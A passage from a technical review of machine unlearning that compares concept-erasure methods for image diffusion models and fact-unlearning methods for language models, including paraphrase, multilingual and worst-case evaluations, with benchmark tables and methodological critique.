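| Original model | 91.60 | 80.63 | 17.94 | 93.24 |
| ESD-x | 39.92 | 69.89 | 10.76 | 68.37 |
| MACE | 9.05 | 68.84 | 2.40 | 30.40 |
| Receler | 7.09 | 8.71 | 1.76 | 4.96 |
| CRCE | 26.31 | 79.56 | 1.29 | 87.02 |

CRCE preserved similar concepts best of these methods, and for objects it did almost as well as the original model. But when prompts used unfamiliar names for an erased object, a quarter of CRCE's pictures still showed it, compared with 9.05% of MACE's. CRCE's low score for celebrities is less informative than it looks. Descriptions such as "dramatic roles veteran" for Tom Cruise could fit hundreds of actors, and even the original model drew the right person from such descriptions only 17.94% of the time.

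Some of the competing methods may have been poorly configured. UCE kept only 14.58% of similar objects in this test, although Moon and colleagues found that it preserved similar concepts fairly well. Xue and colleagues ran it with default settings, perhaps without a list of concepts to preserve. Comparisons with ESD-x are safer because CRCE is built on it.

Even the erasure gain over ESD-x depends heavily on how many names and neighbours are sampled at each update. Xue and colleagues tested 1, 3, 5 and 10 of each on objects, in all 16 combinations. The main results use five names and three neighbours, which left 26.31% of pictures showing the object. Eleven other combinations left between 31.40% and 38.13%, only a little better than ESD-x's 39.92%. Xue and colleagues apparently chose the best setting using the same test names they report results on, so 26.31% is probably optimistic.

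In the remaining four combinations, the number of names equalled the number of neighbours, and the erased object appeared in 48% to 56% of pictures. Xue and colleagues suggest that large numbers of names and neighbours give the model conflicting signals. But one of each failed as badly as ten of each, while ten names and five neighbours worked normally, so a problem in the code seems at least as likely.

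Preservation varies much less. Across the 12 combinations with unequal numbers, the model kept between 78.68% and 81.66% of similar objects, compared with 69.89% for ESD-x. Protecting a sample of closely related concepts therefore seems to help preserve others that aren't on the training list.

The value of the certainty weights is less clear. Adding weights only to the similar concepts reduced the share of pictures still showing the object from 36.00% to 27.53%. Adding them only to the other names reduced it to 34.36%, although Xue and colleagues say the weights matter most for those names. Since every weight is at most 1, weighting the similar concepts also weakens the preservation term. Lowering that whole term by a fixed amount might have much the same effect.

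CRCE can still make a model forget a concept that shares context with the target. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, one of the other names they used for him was "Gotham City antagonist", and afterwards the model couldn't draw Batman properly. Stable Diffusion strongly associates Gotham City with Batman, and CRCE's negative guidance does nothing to preserve the city. Diversified Prompting suggests a possible remedy, which is to pair "Gotham City antagonist" with an anchor such as "a man in Gotham City". Nobody seems to have tested that combination.

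### Protecting what appears beside the target

Kim and colleagues propose ReCARE to address this kind of loss. It looks for harmless things that appear in pictures of the target, instead of having a language model list similar concepts.

For nudity, the original model first generates 500 images from "A photo of a nude person". CLIP finds the 50 words that best match each image, and the program keeps the 100 words that occur most often. Some of these words, such as "naked", describe the target, and others are irrelevant. The program therefore groups the words into six clusters and measures how far each word's embedding $e_t$ lies from the direction of the target's embedding $e_c$:

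$$r(e_t)=\big\|e_t\,(I-e_ce_c^{\top})\big\|_2$$

If both embeddings have length 1, $r$ is the sine of the angle between them. The program discards the cluster with the smallest average, which is too close to nudity, and the one with the largest, which has too little to do with it. It then checks the remaining words one at a time and removes those that pull their cluster too far toward the target. This usually leaves 40 to 70 words. The list for nudity includes "person", "woman" and "posture", and the list for Van Gogh includes "stars", "mountains" and "moonlight".

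Training uses these words in two ways. An ordinary preservation term holds the model's predictions for them in place. The erasure term also uses their predictions as a starting point:

$$\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(H)-\big[\epsilon_\theta(D)-\epsilon_{\text{erase}}\big]\big\|_2^2$$

$D$ is the list of harmless words, and $H$ contains "nudity" and two learned embeddings that bring nudity back. The term $\epsilon_{\text{erase}}$ is the direction associated with them. ReCARE starts from words like "person" instead of the empty prompt that ESD uses.

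Kim and colleagues measure the result by generating pictures from prompts for one harmless concept, such as "a person depicted in austere lateral portrait". CLIP then compares each picture with "person" and 80 unrelated words. The CARE score is the share of pictures for which CLIP ranks "person" first. The table also shows how often the embedding attack CCE brought the target back.

| Method | "Person" kept after erasing nudity | CCE success for nudity (%) | "Stars" kept after erasing Van Gogh | CCE success for Van Gogh (%) |
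|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 56.8 | 0.89 | 64.4 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 53.4 | 0.77 | 13.2 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 27.3 | 0.75 | 12.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 65.5 | 0.76 | 57.0 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 19.6 | 0.31 | 4.0 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 11.1 | 0.90 | 6.0 |

ReCARE resists the attack about as well as STEREO or better, and does far less damage to the harmless concept. Filtering the word list helps. Without any filtering, CCE's success rate for nudity rose from 11.14% to 27.05%, and the CARE score fell from 0.94 to 0.88. Filtering AdvUnlearn's retain set helped in a similar way.

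These scores also show that FID can miss the loss of related concepts. After MACE erased Van Gogh's style, its FID was 12.60, better than the original model's 14.12, but its CARE score for stars was only 0.05.

ReCARE's preservation scores come from an easy test, because "person" and "stars" are both on its training lists. For nudity, Kim and colleagues tested nine more words, including "woman", "lady" and "mannequin", but those are on the list too. Testing unlisted words such as "nurse" or "swimmer" would show whether the protection extends beyond the training words, as Xue and colleagues' held-out neighbours do for CRCE.

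The CARE score calls for some caution. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.905 across five models and three concepts. But when Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar image-and-text model, AdvUnlearn's score for "person" rose from 0.36 to 0.80, while ReCARE's fell from 0.94 to 0.40. AdvUnlearn went from second lowest to highest, although they say the ranking stayed consistent. Some of the AdvUnlearn results also look odd. It produced nudity in 23.64% of pictures from ordinary prompts but only 1.23% under UnlearnDiffAtk, which should make nudity more likely.

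Small differences in the CARE score may also be noise. As Kim and colleagues raised the weight of the preservation term from 0.5 to 1.5, the scores were 0.88, 0.85, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.82. More preservation shouldn't make the harmless concept harder to draw, so a gap of a few hundredths between methods probably doesn't mean much.

ReCARE's list for the tench includes perch, pike, bass and walleye, all fish that a developer would want to keep, but Kim and colleagues report a score only for "freshwater". They could run a more demanding test by leaving perch and pike out of training and checking whether the model still draws them.

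## Does paraphrasing the data help language models forget?

Paraphrasing often helps, but how much depends on the unlearning algorithm and on how the model first learned the facts. A developer can add paraphrases to the forget set, so that the model unlearns each fact in several wordings. The original training data may also have contained several wordings of a fact. A tester can use paraphrases to check whether the fact is gone, even if the model never trained on any.

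The size of the target also matters. Some experiments remove single facts, such as the name of someone's father, and try to keep everything else about that person. Others remove a whole person or topic. All the experiments below use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading systems.

### Teaching a second model what to forget

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, introduced a method called Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD). Logits are the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next token. ULD trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracts its logits from those of the original model:

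$$l_{\text{new}}(Y\mid X)=l(Y\mid X)-\alpha\,l_a(Y\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the next token, $l_a$ is the assistant's output, and $\alpha$ sets how strong the forgetting is. Suppose the forget set is a biography of Isaac Newton. After "Isaac Newton was a famous", the assistant gives "physicist" a high score, so the subtraction makes "physicist" less likely. After "Aristotle was a famous", the assistant should score all words about equally, which leaves the original model's answer unchanged.

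The subtraction works only if the assistant can answer the question as worded. An assistant that has learned the answer to "When was Newton born?" may give no answer a higher probability than the others when someone asks for his date of birth, and the subtraction would then leave the original model's answer unchanged. Ji and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 write two paraphrases of every question and answer in the forget set.

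They also had it write two false answers to each question and added these to the retain data, where the assistant learns to score all words equally. They did this to stop the assistant from giving the memorised answer to any question of a similar form.

Their main tests use TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. The target model has learned about all 200 and has to forget everything about 20 of them. The paraphrases increased the forget set from 400 pairs to 1,200. The next table shows what each addition contributed. Answer overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the true answer's wording the model reproduces in the same order.

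| Data added for ULD | Forget quality (higher is better) | Answer overlap, forgotten authors (%) | Answer overlap, retained authors (%) | Model utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{-7}$ | 13.7 | 34.1 | 0.53 |
| False answers only | $10^{-9}$ | 43.8 | 84.1 | 0.63 |
| Paraphrases only | 0.51 | 12.7 | 72.3 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.52 | 42.4 | 86.4 | 0.62 |
| Comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors | 1.0 | 39.8 | 98.2 | 0.62 |

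Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the comparison model in the last row. A value near zero means the test detects a clear difference between the two models, while 0.51 means it detects no significant difference. Paraphrases accounted for nearly all of the increase from near zero to 0.51. They also more than doubled the answer overlap for retained authors, so the wider forget set didn't harm what the model was supposed to keep.

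The false answers raised the overlap for forgotten authors from about 13% to near the 39.8% of a model that had never seen those authors. Such a model can still repeat words from the question and guess sensibly, so the much lower score without false answers suggests that the unlearned model was producing nonsense.

The test for forget quality somewhat favours training on paraphrases. It compares the probability the model gives to a paraphrased correct answer with the probability it gives to false answers, but it keeps the question in its original wording. A model trained on paraphrased answers should do well on this test, and the result doesn't show whether the forgetting would hold up if the question were reworded. The paraphrases also tripled the number of forget examples, and no run in the comparison repeated the original pairs three times.

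ULD does not change the original model's weights and needs the assistant model for every answer. Like a filter on finished images, it therefore gives no protection once the weights are public.

### Do other algorithms benefit from the same data?

When Ji and colleagues used the added data with other unlearning methods, all the methods they highlight got worse. One was negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common method that lowers the probability of the original answers. For NPO combined with a retain loss, forget quality fell from 0.07 to 0.0001 and model utility from 0.32 to 0.08.

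The paraphrases may not be the cause, because Ji and colleagues added them along with the false answers. When the retain data includes questions about the forgotten authors, NPO's retain loss may preserve some of the predictions that NPO is meant to change. Adding only the paraphrases would have been a fairer test.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned three models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts. They also took a model that had learned all 200 authors in TOFU and tried to remove everything about two of them. As the forget set, they used either the exact text from fine-tuning, one new wording of each fact, or several new wordings.

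They used gradient ascent and task vectors, the two drastic methods from the earlier tests on image models. Each step of gradient ascent changes the weights $\theta$ to increase the loss $\ell$ on the forget set $D$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\,\ell(\theta_t,x)$$

For task vectors, $\theta_{\text{overfit}}$ stands for the weights of a copy that has overfitted the forget set, and the new weights are

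$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}}-\theta)$$

More steps or a larger $\alpha$ remove more of the target but also do more damage. Wu and colleagues therefore ran each algorithm at a range of strengths and plotted how much wanted knowledge remained against how much unwanted knowledge remained. They divided both quantities by their values before unlearning, and their normalised score is the area under the resulting curve. A score of 0.5 means the model loses wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate, and higher scores are better. The test wordings appear in neither the fine-tuning data nor the forget set.

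The table averages their scores over the different models and ways of learning the facts.

| What the model had to forget | Algorithm | One new wording | Several new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single facts | Gradient ascent | 0.610 | 0.625 |
| 100 single facts | Task vectors | 0.617 | 0.680 |
| Two whole authors | Gradient ascent | 0.610 | 0.615 |
| Two whole authors | Task vectors | 0.615 | 0.620 |

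Training on several wordings clearly helped the task-vector method remove single facts but made little difference to gradient ascent. Each score covers a range of unlearning strengths, so a longer forget set shouldn't improve the score just by making the unlearning stronger.

Paraphrases help both the task-vector method and ULD, possibly because each method first teaches a model the forget set and then subtracts what it learned. If that model is trained on only one wording of a fact, it can memorise the sentence, and subtraction removes little else. Training on several wordings makes it more likely to learn the fact they share. Gradient ascent has no such learning stage, so paraphrases may help it less. This explanation fits the results of both papers, but neither paper tests it.

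Paraphrasing gave almost no benefit when the model had to forget whole authors. Twenty questions about one person already vary a lot, so paraphrasing each may add little. The TOFU test also had less room to show an improvement, because before unlearning the models gave the correct answers to reworded questions an average probability of only 0.12 to 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.68 for the single facts.

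### Does it matter how the model learned the fact?

Wu and colleagues found that a fact was easier to remove if the model had learned it from several wordings, though one might expect the reverse. They fine-tuned some models on one description of each fact and others on three. By their count, the models trained on three did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, although their printed scores seem to give 43.

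Half of those comparisons use a second score that gives an advantage to models that knew the facts better at the start. It plots the actual levels of knowledge instead of dividing by the starting values, and joins each curve to the point where both levels are 1. Suppose wanted and unwanted facts both start at level $s$. The two scores are then related by

$$\text{unnormalised score}-0.5=s^2\,(\text{normalised score}-0.5)$$

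For Llama 2, $s$ was about 0.47 after learning from one wording and 0.68 after learning from three. If both models had a normalised score of 0.62, their unnormalised scores would be about 0.53 and 0.56, so the second model would score higher even though it forgot no more selectively. The unnormalised score was higher after learning from three wordings in all 24 comparisons, but this is weak evidence that the extra wordings make unlearning easier.

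Three wordings still do better on the normalised scores, but by less, with an average of 0.635 compared with 0.605. Several wordings probably help because they lead the model to store the fact in a form they all share, so weakening it for one wording also weakens it for the others.

Paraphrasing the original data also has a drawback, because the model learns the private facts more thoroughly. If unlearning halved Llama 2's knowledge, the average probability on unseen wordings would fall to 0.34 after learning from three wordings, but to about 0.24 after learning from one. The developer would therefore have to unlearn more strongly after training on three wordings to keep the facts equally secret.

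The text surrounding a fact in the original data had a larger effect than the number of wordings. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on short biographies, each containing many facts about one person. Removing single facts from these models was much harder, and most normalised scores were close to 0.5. With gradient ascent, the average score was 0.48 when the forget set contained one new wording and 0.47 when it contained several. With task vectors, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53.

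Two changes made facts easier to remove. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the model had to forget everything about 12 people instead of 100 scattered facts, and by 0.09 to 0.14 when each biography was a list of separate sentences. It is apparently hard to remove one fact from a passage while keeping the others that the model learned alongside it.

Most text on the web looks more like a biography than a list of isolated facts. A celebrity might want a model to forget their family but remember their career, though the model learned about both from the same articles. Paraphrasing the request may not help much in that case. Wu and colleagues suggest separating sensitive facts from the rest before training, but developers rarely know in advance which facts people will ask them to remove.

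### Counting a fact as forgotten only if every wording fails

Most tests use one question per fact. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, ask about each fact in many ways and count it as forgotten only if the model never gives the correct answer. For their own collection of little-known historical facts, they test 15 paraphrases of each question. They also test each paraphrase after showing the model three unrelated questions with their answers, because such examples can encourage a model to answer. They use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each response is correct.

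The combined score is strict. If a model answered each of the 30 versions correctly 5% of the time, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one correct answer would be

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

In practice, the results aren't independent, since a model that fails on one wording will often fail on a similar one. But the calculation shows that a model can look almost safe on one question and still reveal most of the facts to someone who keeps asking. The facts are names, dates and places, so lucky guesses should be rare.

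Measuring accuracy on the worst case across wordings, instead of on one wording, raised the original Llama 3.2 model's accuracy by 31 percentage points, to 76%, and the unlearned models' accuracy by up to 43 points. Some of the increase is therefore unrelated to unlearning, because even an unedited model answers some wordings of a question correctly and not others.

On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, worst-case accuracy was 17 points higher for the original model and 6 to 28 points higher for the unlearned ones. Because this increase varies, a single question can make the gap between two methods look too small or too large. Singh and colleagues also report that the ranking of methods on RWKU changed when they replaced ROUGE, which compares wording, with the judge. This change comes from the scoring, not the paraphrases.

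Singh and colleagues also trained every unlearned model in the table below on a forget set with five paraphrases of each historical question, and tested the models on different wordings. Answer quality is the share of comparisons on general requests that the unlearned model wins against the original. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means the two models are equally good. The last column shows how many facts could be recovered after fine-tuning the unlearned model on unrelated text.

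| Method | Facts recovered by any wording (%) | Accuracy on retained facts (%) | Answer quality | Facts recovered after unrelated fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60.1 | 0.50 | – |
| SimNPO | 32 | 50.4 | 0.10 | – |
| RMU | 12 | 59.1 | 0.37 | 14 |
| NPO | 6 | 44.8 | 0.27 | – |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 46.8 | 0.22 | 51 |
| KL divergence | 1 | 51.3 | 0.36 | 40 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 0.48 | 3 |

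Paraphrased data isn't enough by itself, since anywhere from 0% to 32% of the facts remained recoverable with the same forget set. This is a fairly demanding test of selective forgetting because it targets single facts, and the retained facts concern the same five historical topics.

The best overall result comes from JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues developed. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to the questions it should forget and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

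$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the "KL divergence" method in the table uses directly. The difference between the two methods is greatest at the start of training. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal. The total size of the gradient with respect to the logits is $2(1-q)$ for the Kullback–Leibler loss and

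$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

for the Jensen–Shannon loss. At $q=0.001$, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The Kullback–Leibler loss therefore changes the model sharply at first, before the retain loss has anything to correct. JensUn starts gently, so the retain loss can limit the damage as it appears.

Even a low worst-case score over many wordings can't show that the knowledge is gone. When Singh and colleagues tested the model trained with KL divergence, it revealed 1% of the facts, but 40% after fine-tuning on unrelated text. The paraphrases had trained it to avoid the answers, as some image models avoid a concept they can still generate. The model trained with JensUn revealed 3% after the same fine-tuning. It revealed 23% after fine-tuning on its own retain set, but doubling the number of unlearning steps reduced this to 3%.

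RWKU's forget set for removing knowledge about a person consists of repetitive paragraphs, which Singh and colleagues considered varied enough without added paraphrases. They removed knowledge about ten people at once from Phi-3 Mini. In the worst case over nine paraphrases, JensUn reduced correct answers from 78.6% to 6.1% on direct questions and from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank sentences.

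Retained knowledge suffered much more when the model unlearned whole people than when it unlearned single facts. Accuracy on retained questions fell from 60.8% to 42.4%, compared with 60.1% to 56.0% for the historical facts. Removing whole people may do more damage. Another reason, according to Singh and colleagues, is that the retained questions in RWKU are completely different from the retain data used in training.

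### Are some paraphrases harder to forget than others?

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) divides paraphrases into 25 types, one of which is the unchanged question. The others include replacing a word with a synonym, changing the word order, switching between active and passive, and turning a question into a command. GPT-5.4 wrote 52,916 paraphrases of the questions in TOFU, which Skow and colleagues use to test unlearned models, not to train them.

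The wording of a request can make a noticeable difference. After unlearning, one model gave the correct answer a likelihood of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me the full name of the author", but 0.621 when it was reordered to begin "What is the full name". Across three models, paraphrases that changed a modal verb such as "can" or "could" left the answer most accessible.

That doesn't necessarily mean modal verbs are good at getting around unlearning. Questions with modal verbs gave the correct answer a higher likelihood than other types of paraphrase in 77.7% of comparisons before unlearning and 67.6% afterwards. They were easier for the model from the start, and unlearning reduced their advantage. Changes between questions and commands, by contrast, rose from 53.7% to 58.1%. The comparisons cover at most 100 questions per type, and only 28 for modal verbs, so small differences in the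 ranking aren't reliable.

A change of script had a much stronger effect. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. In one example, unlearning reduced the likelihood of the correct answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the test question also used the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question used the usual Hindi script. The model had learned to suppress the answer for only one way of writing the question.

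### Unlearning in several languages

Translation can be seen as a more extreme form of paraphrase, since it changes every word but keeps the meaning. Skow and colleagues tested unlearning in 174 combinations of language and script. To measure what remains, they compare the likelihood of the correct answer in three models:

$$R=\frac{p_U-p_O}{p_{FT}-p_O}$$

Here $p_U$ is the likelihood in the unlearned model, $p_{FT}$ is the likelihood before unlearning, and $p_O$ comes from a model that never saw the forget set. $R$ is 0 if the unlearned model has lost all its extra knowledge and 1 if it has lost none.

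They first unlearned in a single language. With SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, this removed 97.2% of the extra likelihood in that language. But among the other languages in which the model could give the answer, only 30% reached 90% removal. On average, about half the knowledge remained in the worst language.

The obvious solution is to translate the forget set into every language that matters. Skow and colleagues tried this with nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages. They stopped each run at the same level of forgetting in the languages used for training, so that a run wouldn't look better just because it unlearned more strongly.

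| Languages in the forget set | Answers that fully reveal a fact (%) | Gibberish on forget questions (%) | Drop in likelihood of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3 | 3.1 | 0.129 |
| Best set of three | 19.6 | 12.9 | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7 | 16.9 | 0.130 |

Adding languages greatly reduced the leaks but also made the model produce gibberish more often. Training with six languages damaged retained facts about as much as training with English alone. Three languages look better on that measure partly because Skow and colleagues chose the set after seeing the results, picking the best one that kept the loss of retained knowledge within a limit.

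A developer can't know the best set in advance, so they propose a method called COVER to predict it. COVER uses harmless text that is available in every language. For each pair of languages, it measures how closely the model's internal representation of a text matches that of its translation, then subtracts the similarity to the closest text that isn't a translation. Averaging the differences gives a margin $M_{s\to t}$ from source language $s$ to target language $t$. The simplest version chooses the set $S$ with the highest value of

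$$F(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S}M_{s\to t}$$

where $T$ contains the languages left out of the forget set. A high value means that, on average, each of these has at least one close match in the set. The full version also uses the results of earlier unlearning runs to score the candidates. Once COVER has chosen three languages, the model trains on translations of the forget set into those languages, with no paraphrases added.

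Compared with the average over all possible sets of three languages, COVER reduced the remaining knowledge in the other languages by 7.8% to 27.3% on new sets of TOFU authors. The gain was largest for Tiny Aya, a multilingual model, and smallest for Llama. In the Llama test, COVER gained 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.9 across training orders, while reusing the best set from an earlier request gained 11.3. For Aya and Qwen, the full version chose the same languages as the simple formula, so using the earlier results did not change the choice.

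With COVER, the models still fully revealed about a quarter of the facts when they wrote their own answers. Compared with randomly chosen languages, COVER lowered this share from 29.4% to 25.6% for Aya but raised gibberish from 1.5% to 4.4%. For Qwen, the share fell by about two points, but correct answers about retained facts also fell, from 75.2% to 71.6%. Llama improved on all three measures.

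The gains were smaller for real news articles with human translations. When the prompt was the start of an article, COVER reduced the remaining knowledge by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen. Both models also became worse at reproducing the articles they were meant to keep.

Some of the remaining leaks may come from SimNPO, the algorithm Skow and colleagues used in the COVER experiments. In Singh and colleagues' tests, SimNPO left 32% of the historical facts recoverable, even after training on five paraphrases of every question. Repeating the COVER experiments with JensUn in the same languages would show how much the choice of algorithm matters.

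### Can a smaller forget set work better?

A developer can also improve unlearning by removing examples from the forget set. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found that unlearning does more damage when the questions in the forget set have widely scattered internal representations. UPCORE finds the outliers by running an isolation forest on the model's representations of the questions. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and identifies examples that end up alone after only a few splits. UPCORE removes the 10% that are easiest to isolate, then unlearns the rest.

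Patil and colleagues tested this on whole topics, each made up of related factual questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after gradient ascent. The first two columns give the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forget set | Whole topic to forget (lower is better) | Closely related questions to keep (higher is better) | Model utility (higher is better) |
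|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| Complete | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 10% removed | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

UPCORE removed the topic about as thoroughly as unlearning with the complete forget set, and did much less damage to general performance. The model also forgot most of the examples that UPCORE had left out, with an overlap of 0.053 on those questions. Leaving out random examples gave a similar result, so forgetting doesn't spread to the omitted examples only when they are outliers.

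The same kind of spread lowered the score on closely related questions from 0.820 to 0.190, even with UPCORE. Someone removing a whole topic benefits when forgetting spreads to examples that the forget set left out, but someone removing a single fact would also lose closely related facts.

Patil and colleagues measured the trade-off over the course of unlearning as the area under a curve of model utility against forgetting. On rephrased questions, UPCORE scored 0.279, compared with 0.257 for the complete forget set. On the original wording, the scores for gradient ascent were 0.387 and 0.343. UPCORE therefore keeps about half of its advantage when the wording changes, without training on paraphrases. On prompts written to get around the unlearning, the scores were 0.335 and 0.291.

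These results don't show that paraphrases are unnecessary. UPCORE removes unusual facts, while paraphrasing adds new wordings of existing facts, so a developer could do both. The order might matter, because if the developer paraphrased first, UPCORE could remove an unusual wording as an outlier, even though that wording may be the most important one to train on. Removing outlying facts before paraphrasing would avoid this problem.
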